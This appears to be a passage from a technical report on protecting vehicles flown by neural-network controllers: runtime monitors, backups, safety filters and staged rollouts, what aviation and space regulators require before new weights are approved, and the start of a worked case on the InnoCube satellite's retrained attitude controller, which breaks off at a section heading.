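Engineers use tests and proofs to check new weights before flight. During flight, runtime assurance protects the vehicle whatever the weights are. A simpler, trusted monitor corrects or replaces the network's commands before the vehicle breaks a limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that engineers don't have to verify this protection again when they change the controller. They stress, however, that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

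A system of this kind already protects human pilots. The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16s in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

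### Command and rate limits

The simplest protection is to clip every command to a fixed range. This limits the effect of each command but not the combined effect of many. If software clips a satellite's angular acceleration to 1°/s², a controller with faulty weights can still spin the satellite up to 60°/s in a minute by always accelerating it in the same direction.

A tight limit also weakens a good controller. For example, if software clips commands to ±0.5 in the scalar loop xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ, no controller can bring the vehicle back once |xₖ| exceeds 2.5.

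A rate limit restricts how much the command can change between steps. It protects actuators and flexible parts from sudden jumps, but it also delays corrections. Suppose the command can change by only 0.5 per step, and the network's last command was +1, away from the target. A backup controller then needs four steps to reach −1, and it can recover only from distances below 2.8 instead of 5. Engineers should therefore apply the rate limit to the network alone, if the actuators can handle faster command changes from the backup.

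### Switching to a trusted backup

In the Simplex architecture, a monitor watches the vehicle and switches control from the network to a simpler backup when necessary. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a way to introduce new control software while a system is running, and demonstrates it on equipment that deposits thin films on semiconductors.

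The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. A drone that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 8 m to stop from 4 m/s and 12.5 m from 5 m/s. If it is flying at 5 m/s and is 8 m from a wall, it has not broken any limit yet, but no controller can prevent the collision.

The scalar plant shows what this protection costs. Let the actuator limit u to between −1 and 1. A backup that pushes towards the target at full strength recovers from any distance below 5. If the monitor checks only the vehicle's state, it has to assume that the network's next command will be the worst possible one, which moves the vehicle from x to 1.2x + 1. This distance must stay below 5, so the monitor has to take over at

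x = (5 − 1)/1.2 = 3.33

The incumbent (a = 1) recovers from almost 5, so the monitor takes control away from it in many states that it would have handled. Delays make the cost much higher:

| Commands the network can give before the backup acts | Takeover distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | None is safe |

After four bad commands, even a vehicle that started on target is beyond recovery. At 50 commands a second, this takes 0.08 seconds.

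Most of the disadvantage disappears if the monitor can check each command before it reaches the actuators. In an algorithm that Hobbs and colleagues describe in their 2021 tutorial, the monitor predicts the next state under the proposed command. If the backup could recover from that state, the monitor allows the command; otherwise, it substitutes the backup's command. At a distance of 4.5, the incumbent's command of −1 would bring the vehicle to 4.4, so the monitor allows it. A command of +1 would take the vehicle to 6.4, so the monitor blocks it.

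The prediction needs a margin for error. With gusts of up to 0.1 per step, the backup can hold the vehicle only within 4.5, so the monitor has to keep the predicted distance within 4.4. Damage can invalidate the calculation. If the plant's growth factor rises from 1.2 to 1.25, the backup recovers only from distances below 4. With a state-only monitor that takes over at 3.33, one bad command may then carry the vehicle to 5.2. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) warns that Simplex may fail after a physical failure for this reason. Operators who update a controller because of damage should therefore recalculate the backup's limits first.

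The monitor can test whether the predicted next state is recoverable by simulating the backup's manoeuvre from it, since no simple formula gives the recoverable states of a real vehicle. It checks that the manoeuvre breaks no limit and ends in a condition known to be safe, such as a holding circle for an aeroplane or a safe orbit for a satellite. The simulation becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

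This method doesn't require a proven backup, because if the backup finds no safe manoeuvre at some step, the vehicle can follow the last safe one it found. In principle, the incumbent network could therefore serve as the backup for its own update if the simulation is accurate enough.

### Filters that change a command as little as possible

Repeated switching between the network and the backup, called chattering, can wear out actuators. Suppose a network with faulty weights commands +1 at every step, and the monitor keeps the predicted distance within 4.9. From a distance of 4, the backup controls the vehicle for four steps. The monitor then accepts one command from the network, which pushes the vehicle back out to 4.5, and the backup takes over again. From then on, the backup is in control for about nine steps in ten. One remedy is to latch the backup, so that it keeps control until the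 vehicle meets a separate release condition.

A filter makes a more gradual correction. For a vehicle that moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, it solves this problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_net‖²

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here u_net is the network's command and u is the command the vehicle carries out. The barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its border. The first term of the condition is the rate at which h changes under the command u. The function α increases with h and is zero at the border, so h may fall quickly when the vehicle is far inside the set, but may not fall at all at the border. The filter passes the network's command unchanged if it meets the condition, and otherwise replaces it with the closest command that does.

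For the vehicle that turns about a single axis, a limit of 5°/s on the turn rate ω gives h = 25 − ω². With α(h) = h and a positive turn rate, the condition becomes

u ≤ (25 − ω²)/(2ω)

The table shows what happens if the network keeps commanding +3°/s²:

| Turn rate (°/s) | Command applied, α(h) = h | Command applied, α(h) = 5h |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 4.9 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

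Braking commands always pass. A larger α makes the filter intervene later but more abruptly.

The command has to affect the rate of change of h directly. This rules out a limit on the angle alone, because an acceleration changes the turn rate before it changes the angle. At every point in the safe set, there also has to be a command within the actuators' limits that satisfies the inequality. Finding such a function for a complicated vehicle is as hard as finding the invariant sets in the previous section. The vehicle also needs a backup in case the software finds no solution in time.

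Hobbs and colleagues simulated a vehicle approaching an obstacle and found that filters and switches kept it within similar regions, though the filters were slightly more cautious. A filter's main advantage is therefore that it is smoother, though a switch is easier to analyse.

### Limits on the reference

A reference governor changes the target given to a controller instead of the controller's output. If an operator ordered a 30° turn, the two-neuron network would turn the vehicle at up to 15°/s, three times the limit. A governor can divide the order into four turns of 7.5° and start each one after the vehicle has settled. The peak rate is then 3.8°/s with the incumbent weights and 4.4°/s with the altered weight.

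However, these figures depend on the weights. An update that made the vehicle reach 0.7°/s per degree of error would exceed the limit on every 7.5° turn, and faulty weights could spin the vehicle even if the target never moved. A governor in front of a network therefore protects against unreasonable orders but not against a bad update.

It is more useful when the network produces the target and a trusted controller follows it, as on The Aerospace Corporation's satellite. In their 2026 account of that satellite's tests, Hobbs and colleagues explain that protection at this level has to rely on governors or switches. These often intervene unnecessarily, and they cannot directly enforce limits on torque or speed.

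### Watchdogs

A watchdog predicts poor performance and raises an alarm, but does not correct the command. The Aerospace Corporation's watchdog, BetterNet, is a statistical model that relates the values inside the network to a measure of performance. Engineers fit it to simulated flights beforehand. It outputs a predicted performance and an outlier score, which shows whether the current situation resembles those simulations.

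Hobbs and colleagues evaluated BetterNet on the satellite's flight data. Besides avoiding the Sun, the network had to keep the sensor within 30° of its target. Predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, and at about 1,250 seconds the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement as it turned to avoid the Sun. The outlier score stayed low, so the situation was similar to the simulated ones.

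A warning of nearly six minutes would give an operator or a backup time to act. But this was a single event, so it does not show how often the watchdog misses problems or raises false alarms. The network had also behaved correctly, since avoiding the Sun mattered more than pointing. BetterNet predicted a conflict between two requirements, which does not show that it would detect faulty weights.

This kind of watchdog needs new checks after every update, unlike a monitor of the vehicle's state. In the two-neuron network, for instance, rescaling a neuron's weights can double its output without changing any command. A watchdog fitted to the old values could then raise a false alarm. After other weight changes, it could miss a real problem.

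### The ASTM standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21, sets out requirements for the switching design. ASTM, a standards organisation, wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It surrounds the untrusted function, such as a neural network, with four trusted components:

- an input manager, which checks the data
- a safety monitor, which detects misbehaviour
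- one or more recovery functions, which serve as backups
- a switch, which passes on the output of exactly one controller at a time.

The designer sets the bounds that the vehicle must not cross and a threshold inside them at which the backup takes over. For the scalar plant with the state-only monitor, the bound is 5 and the threshold is 3.33. The designer must also account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and prevent harmful transients during switching.

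The protection applies only where the monitor can detect a problem and a backup can recover from it. ASTM calls this region the coverage. If the scalar vehicle's position sensor works only up to a distance of 4, the coverage ends at 4, even though the backup could recover from almost 5. The state-only monitor then has to take over at (4 − 1)/1.2 = 2.5. The system guarantees nothing outside the coverage, so the designer has to ensure that nobody uses it there.

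For updates, the main benefit of the 2021 edition is that developers can upgrade the untrusted function after certification, which ASTM says is meant to keep changes to the approval small. This doesn't lower the standard for the function itself, and ASTM warns designers in the text not to use runtime assurance to make up for poor design.

### Releasing an update in stages

Even with a monitor in place, operators should hand control to an updated controller gradually. *Consistency in Dynamic Reconfiguration* describes a suitable arrangement in which several versions of a controller run in the same system and one leads. Operators can insert a new version and let it lead while software checks its output and the state of the plant. If the software detects a fault, another version takes over, if necessary the highly reliable safety controller.

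The first stage is to run the update in shadow, where it receives the same observations as the current version and the vehicle records its commands but does not carry them out. This reveals late commands, wrong units, software crashes, and observations on which the two versions disagree. It does not test the closed loop, because the current version still decides where the vehicle goes. In the single-neuron example, a shadow run that stayed near the target would not reveal that the update (a = 0.9) diverges when it starts from 4.7. To learn more from the same recording, engineers can simulate the update flying from each recorded state.

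The update then gets control in a small part of the operating domain, and the operator widens this part only when the flights meet criteria set beforehand. A plan for a satellite might look like this, with invented figures:

| Stage | Where the update has control | Widen when | Return to the incumbent when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Nowhere | No late or invalid command in seven days, and engineers have explained all large differences | Not applicable |
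| Small turns | Turns up to 5°, during radio contact | 300 turns without a takeover | Any takeover |
| Medium turns | Turns up to 30° | 300 more turns, with peak wheel speed no more than 5% above the incumbent's | Any takeover, or wheel speed above that limit |
| Full use | Whole operating domain | Not applicable | More takeovers per month than the incumbent had |

The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the takeover rate after 300 turns without a takeover. The count has to restart at each stage, because small turns provide little evidence about large ones.

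Early on, the monitor should also hand back control well before it has to. If it returns the scalar vehicle to the incumbent at a distance of 1.9, the vehicle is still recoverable after two bad commands.

The old weights must stay on board throughout, in memory that the update cannot overwrite. Operators should store the matching monitor thresholds, filter settings and inner-loop gains with them, because the old weights may not work with new settings. Operators should decide in advance who or what can order a return to the old weights. If a faulty update turns a satellite's antenna away from Earth, a command from the ground may never reach it. An on-board timer can solve this by restoring the old weights unless operators confirm the update within, say, six hours.

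### Why a return may take time

Loading the old weights restores the old control law immediately, but not the vehicle's earlier state. Suppose an update raises the scalar vehicle's a from the incumbent's 0.9 to 1. The update is better because it can recover from 4.7, but if the operators return to the incumbent while the vehicle is at 4.7, the vehicle diverges. The backup must first bring it inside the incumbent's region of attraction, and takes seven steps at full strength to bring it within 4. Anyone planning a return should therefore calculate the incumbent's region of attraction as well as the update's.

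Some controllers also have a memory. Suppose the incumbent adds 0.1 times the deviation to a running total at each step to correct a steady offset. If it runs in the background for 100 steps while the update holds the vehicle at an offset of 0.5, the total reaches 5, five times the largest command. When the incumbent takes control again, it commands full strength until the total has fallen. Engineers can prevent this by resetting the total or by adjusting it to match the commands the vehicle actually carried out.

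A network like the one from Eschmann and colleagues is harder to restart because nobody can set its memory by hand. It must receive real observations for a while before it takes control, which is a good reason to keep the incumbent running in the background after an update.

Switching controllers can itself disturb the vehicle. If the update's last command is +0.8 and the incumbent's first is −0.8, the jump can shake a solar panel or an antenna boom. Spreading the change over ten steps reduces each jump to 0.16, but delays a correction that may be urgent. Switching back and forth quickly can also destabilise a vehicle, even if each controller would be stable alone. After an automatic return to the incumbent, it is therefore safer to keep it in control until somebody has examined the flight data.

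### What these layers do not limit

A filter can keep a vehicle within every limit even when the vehicle fails its mission. If faulty weights always command +1, a filter that keeps the scalar vehicle within 4.9 holds it at 4.9 indefinitely, and it never reaches its target. Operators therefore have to measure mission performance separately.

Frequent interventions also make the backup a larger risk. Suppose the backup fails once in 1,000 activations. If the current controller triggers it once in 1,000 flights, the vehicle is lost about once in a million flights. If an updated controller triggers it once in ten flights, the loss rate rises to one in 10,000, even though the monitor and backup haven't changed.

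Interventions can also reduce operators' trust. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In tests, they measured when pilots would pull up on their own, and concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained. One pilot said a single unnecessary manoeuvre would probably make pilots switch the system off. A monitor for a network should have a similar limit on false alarms, since an operator who switches it off loses all its protection.

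A monitor also does not protect against hazards that nobody listed. The requirements for Auto GCAS include not activating during landing or aerial refuelling, which a rule about distance from the ground would not cover. Updates make this problem worse because engineers often base limits on how the incumbent behaves. If the incumbent always turns by the shortest route and never points a star camera at the Sun, they may not think to prohibit pointing it there. An update that turns the other way could then damage the camera without triggering the monitor. The list of behaviour to keep, described in the section on testing, can help engineers find such gaps. InnoCube's safety cage, described in the worked case, also protects only against the hazards its designers included.

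Finally, a faulty sensor can give the monitor the same wrong readings as the network. If a gyroscope reads 20 per cent low, a monitor set to act at 5°/s doesn't act until the vehicle is turning at 6.25°/s. Checking that each reading lies within a plausible range would not reveal this error. ASTM therefore also requires the input manager to check measurements against each other using known models of behaviour. Here, a star camera would show that the vehicle had turned 6.25° in a second when the gyroscope measured only 5°.

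## What regulators and space agencies ask for when a model changes

Runtime assurance limits the harm that new weights can do, but someone still has to approve them before flight. The authority needs to know whether the new weights change the approved design, how significant the change is, which evidence the developer has to produce again, and who may approve it. Aviation authorities settled these questions for ordinary software long ago, but their answers for neural networks are still mostly guidance and drafts.

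### New weights as a design change

An aircraft's approved design includes its software and the data that determine how the software behaves. New weights therefore change the design, even if the code that runs the network stays the same.

Authorities treat some data more leniently. For example, airlines load a new navigation database every 28 days without applying for a new design approval. This works because anyone can check an entry, such as the position of a runway, against a published source. A neural network's weights can't be checked this way because they have no published values.

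DO-178C, the software standard that both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept, also has a category, called parameter data items, for files that influence a program without changing its code. Engineers may verify such a file separately from the program if they have shown that the program handles every file of the permitted form, and if they can verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce.

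A file with two gains can meet these conditions, because ten test values for each gain make only 100 combinations. At ten values per weight, the nine weights of the two-neuron network make a billion combinations, and the 2,084 weights of Eschmann and colleagues' quadrotor network make a number of combinations with 2,085 digits. Checking that each weight lies in a permitted range isn't enough. If somebody swaps the two-neuron network's output weights, −1 and +1, both are still in range, but the vehicle accelerates away from its target.

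### Requirements and code coverage

In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a requirement such as "turn no faster than 5°/s" to the lines of code that implement it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a reviewer cannot trace a requirement to a neural network's weights in this way, because people cannot interpret the individual numbers.

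They also point out that code coverage loses its value for neural networks. Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run, so low coverage of ordinary software reveals untested branches. A neural network uses all its neurons on every input, so a single test can give 100 per cent coverage.

The two-neuron network shows that full coverage proves little, because one test can achieve it without detecting a changed weight. A test at rest with an error of −4° makes the first neuron's sum negative and the second's positive, so it runs every line and both outcomes of the comparison with zero in either version. The command is +8°/s² both with the incumbent weights and with the altered weight. At +4°, however, the commands are −8 and −10°/s².

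### Major and minor changes

European and US rules both classify a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise.

EASA's guidance on classifying changes adds a test for software. Each piece of aviation software has an assurance level based on the harm its failure could do, from A for catastrophic failures to E for those with no effect on safety. A change to level A or B code normally counts as major if a failure could have serious effects, unless the change only moves a parameter within a range that engineers verified for the previous approval.

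For most networks, nobody has verified such a range, so the classification depends on the effect of the change. The altered weight in the two-neuron network, for example, would be a major change because it has an appreciable effect on operation, putting the vehicle into safe mode at smaller initial errors than before. Engineers know this only because they simulated the flights. They can often classify a change to ordinary software from its description and then plan the tests, but they need many of the test results before they can classify a change to weights. It is therefore sensible to treat an update as major until the comparison with the incumbent shows otherwise.

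The classification also affects who approves the change. In Europe, a manufacturer with an approved design organisation can classify changes and approve minor ones itself, while major ones generally go to EASA. The FAA also delegates some approvals. Many drones have no certified design. A European operator who flies one under an operational authorisation has to apply for an updated authorisation when the operation or its safety measures change significantly. Satellites have no equivalent of an aircraft's type certificate, so the mission's owner usually decides, often through a board that controls changes to the spacecraft.

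### Evidence to produce again

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects an impact analysis whenever the processor or the development environment changes, to find which objectives engineers have to reassess. The earlier certification does not carry over automatically. The same kind of analysis suits an update. If the network's layout, program and processor stay the same, it might give this result:

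| Evidence | Valid for the new weights? |
|---|---|
| Tests of the program that runs the network | Yes |
| Running time and memory | Yes, after a short check |
| Requirements and operating domain | Yes, unless they prompted the update |
| Records of training data and settings | No |
| Simulated flights, hardware tests and closed-loop proofs | No |
| Tests of the monitor and backup | Yes, if no limit relies on how the incumbent behaved |

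The rows that remain valid mostly concern the computer. Engineers have to replace almost all the evidence about how the vehicle flies, although they can reuse their scenarios, simulators and test equipment.

### The texts written for machine learning

EASA (2026) summarised its own work for other aviation authorities in September. The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, which they described in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). For space, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) has published a handbook on machine learning. The table shows where these texts and the FAA's roadmap stood in early October 2026:

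| Text | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Published guidance, not definitive |
| EASA Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposed rules |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Proposal |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Planned for June 2026 | Apparently still a draft |
| FAA Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance | 2024 | Strategy without detailed rules |
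| ECSS machine-learning handbook | November 2024 | Guidance for space projects |

None of them yet gives a developer a complete procedure for approving new weights.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper centers on learning assurance, which means planned work to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained network must meet its requirements and cope with data it has not seen. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that training must take place offline, separately from operation, and that the approval covers a static network under configuration control. Developers must document the whole process so that an auditor can trace each version to its data and training run. When a network is updated, these records let an assessor see what changed besides the weights. The guidance also covers recording data in service to monitor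 safety and to help investigators after an accident.

The restrictions matter more for flight controllers. At first, EASA will accept supervised learning (training on labelled examples) only where none of the machine-learning parts are at level A or B. It left reinforcement learning for a later issue of its guidance. Loss of control is a catastrophic failure on a passenger aircraft, so a network with full authority over the control surfaces would normally be level A. EASA also does not initially allow a lower level just because the network is part of a larger system.

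The proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August and still listed it as a proposal in September.

The concept papers prepare for formal rules, and NPA 2025-07 is the first step. It responds to the EU's AI Act with general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply these specifications to the regulations for each area of aviation. EASA's September account lists only the first proposal. A developer would presumably learn from the second how the specifications fit with the existing rules on design changes.

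In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it does not permit models to learn during operation in certified environments. Developers train a new model offline and introduce it through a controlled, documented change. Organisations also have to define measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations in service, and keep traceable records.

A retrained network must therefore go through a change process, but it is still unclear how much evidence is enough. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives but has not yet issued guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. Early approvals may not help much either, because the likely first applications that Dubois names in *EASA Closes In on First AI System Certifications* are runway-overrun alerts and traffic detection, and neither involves a network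 that steers the aircraft.

### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

ARP6983 and ED-324 are two numbers for the same planned standard. The August 2025 draft covers supervised learning with fixed weights, for crewed and uncrewed aircraft and for air traffic management. Developers first have to assess the hazards of the function, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment gives a level above C.

The committee's slides treat a deployed network as software that is either correct and qualified, or neither. On that view, a retrained network would have to be qualified as new software, however small the weight change. The draft rules out learning during operation, and the committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue.

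The committee aimed to publish the first issue in June 2026, after a second SAE ballot in March. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee was still working through them four months later. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave 31 December 2026 as the target, so publication may well come after June.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries that the standard may come too late for its own rulemaking, and the FAA thinks it puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished network. The FAA's point is strong for updates, because the same training process can produce one set of weights that flies well and another that does not.

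### Learned and learning systems at the FAA

The FAA's roadmap distinguishes learned systems, whose weights stay fixed after training, from learning systems, whose weights keep changing in operation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first approvals will cover learned systems that are not updated after deployment. The roadmap thus offers no ready way to approve periodic updates, even if each new version has fixed weights. The most natural reading is that each version is another learned system that needs its own approval.

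For each project, the applicant proposes to the FAA how to show compliance, and the two sides record the agreed method in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The function was level D, and the pilot always decided whether to follow the suggestion. Collins described the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The agreed method shows what an authority may accept for a fixed network that gives advice, but a flight controller acts many times a second without waiting for a pilot.

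In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed six characteristics of a trained model that applicants should turn into requirements:

- how closely its output matches the expected output
- its behaviour inside and outside its operating domain
- the expected error of its predictions
- the statistical confidence in its output
- how strongly its output responds to small changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

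An update can be compared with the current version on all six items, but none of them covers closed-loop behavior. Two versions that give nearly the same commands can behave very differently in closed loop, as in the single-neuron example. An applicant with a flight controller would therefore have to add requirements for the vehicle's motion.

The United Kingdom's Military Aviation Authority is similarly cautious and recommends that early applications use models that remain fixed during integration and use, within a defined operating domain (MAA, 2025).

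### Certification gaps for adaptive control

All this guidance postpones learning in flight, although Stephen Jacklin of NASA listed the obstacles in 2008 in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*. Adaptive controllers had no agreed certification process, and engineers had no comprehensive way to show that the controllers' learning would be stable and converge fast enough. They also lacked measures of how well such a controller performs in abnormal conditions. Jacklin expected that closing the gaps would take better simulation, formal software methods, and monitoring of the controller's health in flight.

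The FAA's 2016 report TC-16/4, *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, examined how software that changes its behaviour in operation could satisfy standards written for software that does not. The approach it explored relies largely on requirements and analysis at the level of the whole system.

Progress since then has been uneven. Developers of fixed networks now have a draft process, which Jacklin's adaptive controllers lacked in 2008. Controllers that learn in flight still lack a process, since EASA does not permit them and the SAE and EUROCAE draft excludes them. Runtime monitoring has advanced furthest, as ASTM's standard describes how to surround an untrusted function with a monitor and a backup. Stability proofs can now cover a whole range of weights, but only for small simulated systems. NASA's F-15 flights showed that tracking error alone is not enough to measure performance.

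### Three stages for spacecraft

ECSS handbooks only recommend practices, so a space project has to decide which ones to make binding. An operator who plans updates should settle this in the contract before launch, along with who pays to repeat the tests and who can refuse a new version.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in space projects, where operators distrust autonomous systems because the systems have had too little testing, and do little testing because of that distrust. They expect the use of learning on spacecraft to progress in at least three stages.

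In the first case, which is close to current practice, engineers train the network only on the ground and the spacecraft runs it, which leaves ample time for testing before deployment. In the second, training continues on the ground with new data, and operators send up periodic updates. In the third, the spacecraft itself trains the network. Little testing is possible before new weights take effect, so safety depends heavily on watchdogs and on limits enforced in flight.

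Hobbs and colleagues say that all these stages, not only periodic updates, lack concrete verification steps. Their framework of simulation, hardware tests and flight monitoring describes a likely path for the first two stages, and they leave continuous learning in orbit to future methods. An operator at the second stage could repeat the whole first-stage process for every update. That is the safest option while updates are rare, but it is harder to sustain as they become more frequent.

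### Approving future updates in advance

If a drone's batteries and propellers wore enough to need new weights every two months, but each approval took three, the drone would always fly with weights trained for an earlier condition. An operator facing a long application might also put off correcting a known weakness. The authority could avoid this by approving a plan for future updates along with the first version. The developer would then not need a new application for any update that meets the plan.

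In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration already accepts plans in which a manufacturer describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and how they affect risk. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider defined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. This provision does not apply directly to aircraft and lies outside the part of the Act that NPA 2025-07 addresses. The closest equivalent in aviation is EASA's exception for parameters that stay within a verified range.

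A plan for a flight controller could specify:

- which weights may change and by how much, or how far the commands may differ from those of the approved version
- the operating domain, the vehicle configurations and the training procedure
- the acceptance tests and their pass marks, fixed in advance
- the monitoring in service, and the events that suspend the plan.

The strongest plans would rely on limits that hold for any permitted weights. In the scalar loop, a trained correction that software clips to ±0.1 cannot prevent recovery from distances up to 4.5, whatever its weights. The authority could examine that limit once and leave the correction's weights to the developer. A proven range of weights would serve the same purpose.

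For most real vehicles, nobody can yet prove a useful range, so a plan would have to rely mainly on tests. The authority would then approve a procedure without seeing its results, so the FAA's objection to judging the process instead of the finished network applies fully. A sensible compromise is to require the developer to send the authority the test results for each update and to give the authority a short period to object.

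Small permitted changes can also add up. If each update may raise the failure rate by 10 per cent over the previous version, ten updates can raise it to 2.6 times the original rate. The plan should therefore require each update to be compared with the version the authority originally examined, as well as with the version it replaces.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unacceptable controller will pass. If a test wrongly passes such a controller 5 per cent of the time, a developer who submits 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. The plan should limit the number of attempts, require new scenarios for each, and require the developer to report failed attempts.

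A plan can only cover changes that its writers foresaw. It suits gradual wear better than severe damage, because engineers can measure wear and simulate its range beforehand, while severe damage may make the plant model used in the tests inapplicable. Operators also need new weights most urgently after severe damage, so an emergency procedure with a trusted backup controller is probably safer than a broad advance approval.

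## A worked case: the attitude controller retrained for the InnoCube satellite

InnoCube's attitude controller went through most of the steps described so far. The safety limits changed after launch, the developers retrained the network in simulation and uploaded it by radio, and both versions flew with a monitor running. Djebko and colleagues published their training settings and flight data, so outsiders can check what the evidence supports.

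### The network and the classical controller

InnoCube weighs 4.2 kg and has three reaction wheels, one per axis. When a wheel speeds up, the satellite turns the other way. The satellite also has magnetorquers, electromagnets that turn it by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field. The active controller commands an acceleration for each wheel once a second.

The learned controller has 39 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons and three outputs. Its 11,075 weights are stored in a file of about 105 kB. Most of the inputs describe the attitude error, body rates, wheel speeds and magnetic field, with one value from the current second and one from the previous second. Three more give the last wheel commands that the satellite carried out. The satellite's 40 MHz microcontroller takes about 38 milliseconds to compute a command.

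The classical controller uses a proportional-derivative law:

u = −k_p · s · q − k_d · (1 + |q|²) · ω

The vector q points along the axis of the attitude error, and its length is the sine of half the error angle. The sign s makes the satellite turn in the shorter direction, and ω is the body rate in radians per second. The base gains are k_p = 670 and k_d = 2,500, which give u in revolutions per minute (rpm) per second. The engineers multiply both gains by 0.2 for the satellite's long axis, about which it turns most easily. With the inertias in the team's simulator, the base gains give small errors about the other two axes a natural frequency of 0.22 radians per second and a damping ratio of 0.8.

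### What changed after launch

The original network had a second part that commanded the magnetorquers. Speed measurements from InnoCube's wheels are unreliable below 350 rpm in either direction, so this part had to keep the wheels near 500 rpm. This task, called momentum management, is slow because magnetorquers are weak, and one manoeuvre takes more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes). The first tests in orbit had to fit into radio passes of at most 12 minutes, and later unsupervised experiments could last only 15 minutes. The team therefore flew only the part that commanded the wheels.

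The operators also tightened the safety limits shortly after deployment, then relaxed two of them:

| Quantity | Original training | First flight | Later flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed (rpm) | 16,400 on each axis | 1,000 / 1,000 / 500 | 1,500 / 1,500 / 700 |
| Wheel acceleration (rpm/s) | 336 | 50 | 100 |
| Body rate (°/s) | No limit | 20 | 20 |

The third wheel-speed figure is for the long axis. Software clips commands to the limits on wheel speed and acceleration, but the controller shuts down if the satellite exceeds its body-rate limit.

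With the tighter limit on wheel acceleration, the satellite needs more room to stop. If it is turning at 5°/s about one of its other two axes, it can stop within about 5° at a wheel acceleration of 336 rpm/s, but it needs 16° at 100 rpm/s and 31° at 50 rpm/s. A network that learned to brake late would overshoot under the new limits, though the original network received the last executed command as an input, which may have helped.

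### The retraining

The team started from the existing weights of the wheel part and trained them for another billion steps, twice as many as in the first wheel training. At one command a second, this is almost 32 years of simulated flight, in 100-second manoeuvres. The learning rate was a tenth of its original value.

The simulator now applied the new limits. It also started the wheels at 0 rpm instead of ±500 rpm, and the satellite rotating at up to 5°/s about each axis instead of at rest.

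InnoCube behaves like a weak bar magnet, so the Earth's field twists it, and the magnetorquers have to cancel this effect. The retraining also raised the maximum cancellation error allowed for in training from 10 to 25 per cent. This proved useful when the team gave up its plan to run both sets of magnetorquers together. On the most affected axis, one set can cancel about 0.35 Am² of the measured 0.459 Am². This leaves 24 per cent uncancelled, which is just within the new limit.

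Djebko and colleagues also changed the reward in three ways:

- Body rates became more expensive. Above 10°/s on any axis, the penalty grew as five times the square of the excess, so 12°/s cost 20 points and 15°/s cost 125. The operators had recommended 10°/s to leave a buffer below the limit of 20.
- Abrupt changes between successive commands now reduced the reward. The team expected that the network might otherwise respond to the rate penalty by switching between full acceleration and full braking.
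- Within about 1° of the target, smaller errors now earned more.

The smoothness penalty is a good example of designers anticipating a reward's side effect. Even with the penalty, the network's commands in orbit were more aggressive than the classical controller's. Because of the third change, the retraining did more than adapt the network to new limits. If the new version points more accurately, this extra reward may be the reason.

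Djebko and colleagues do not describe replaying old cases or penalising departures from the original network's commands. Only the small learning rate protected behaviour that the new simulations did not exercise, such as starting a turn with the wheels at 500 rpm.

### Uploading and selecting a network

The satellite's software consists of a fixed program that runs any network of this type and a loader that reads the layer sizes and weights from a file. Returning to the original network would take one radio command if its file is still on board.

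A faulty network file could crash the attitude software, and if the satellite reloaded the file at every restart, it might never recover. InnoCube therefore never loads an uploaded network automatically, so the software restarts without it after a crash. Operators can also force a restart through the separate unit that controls the power supply. The team tests new files on a ground copy of the satellite before using them in orbit. This should catch loading errors, but only a closed-loop test would show how the satellite turns with the new network.

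### The safety cage

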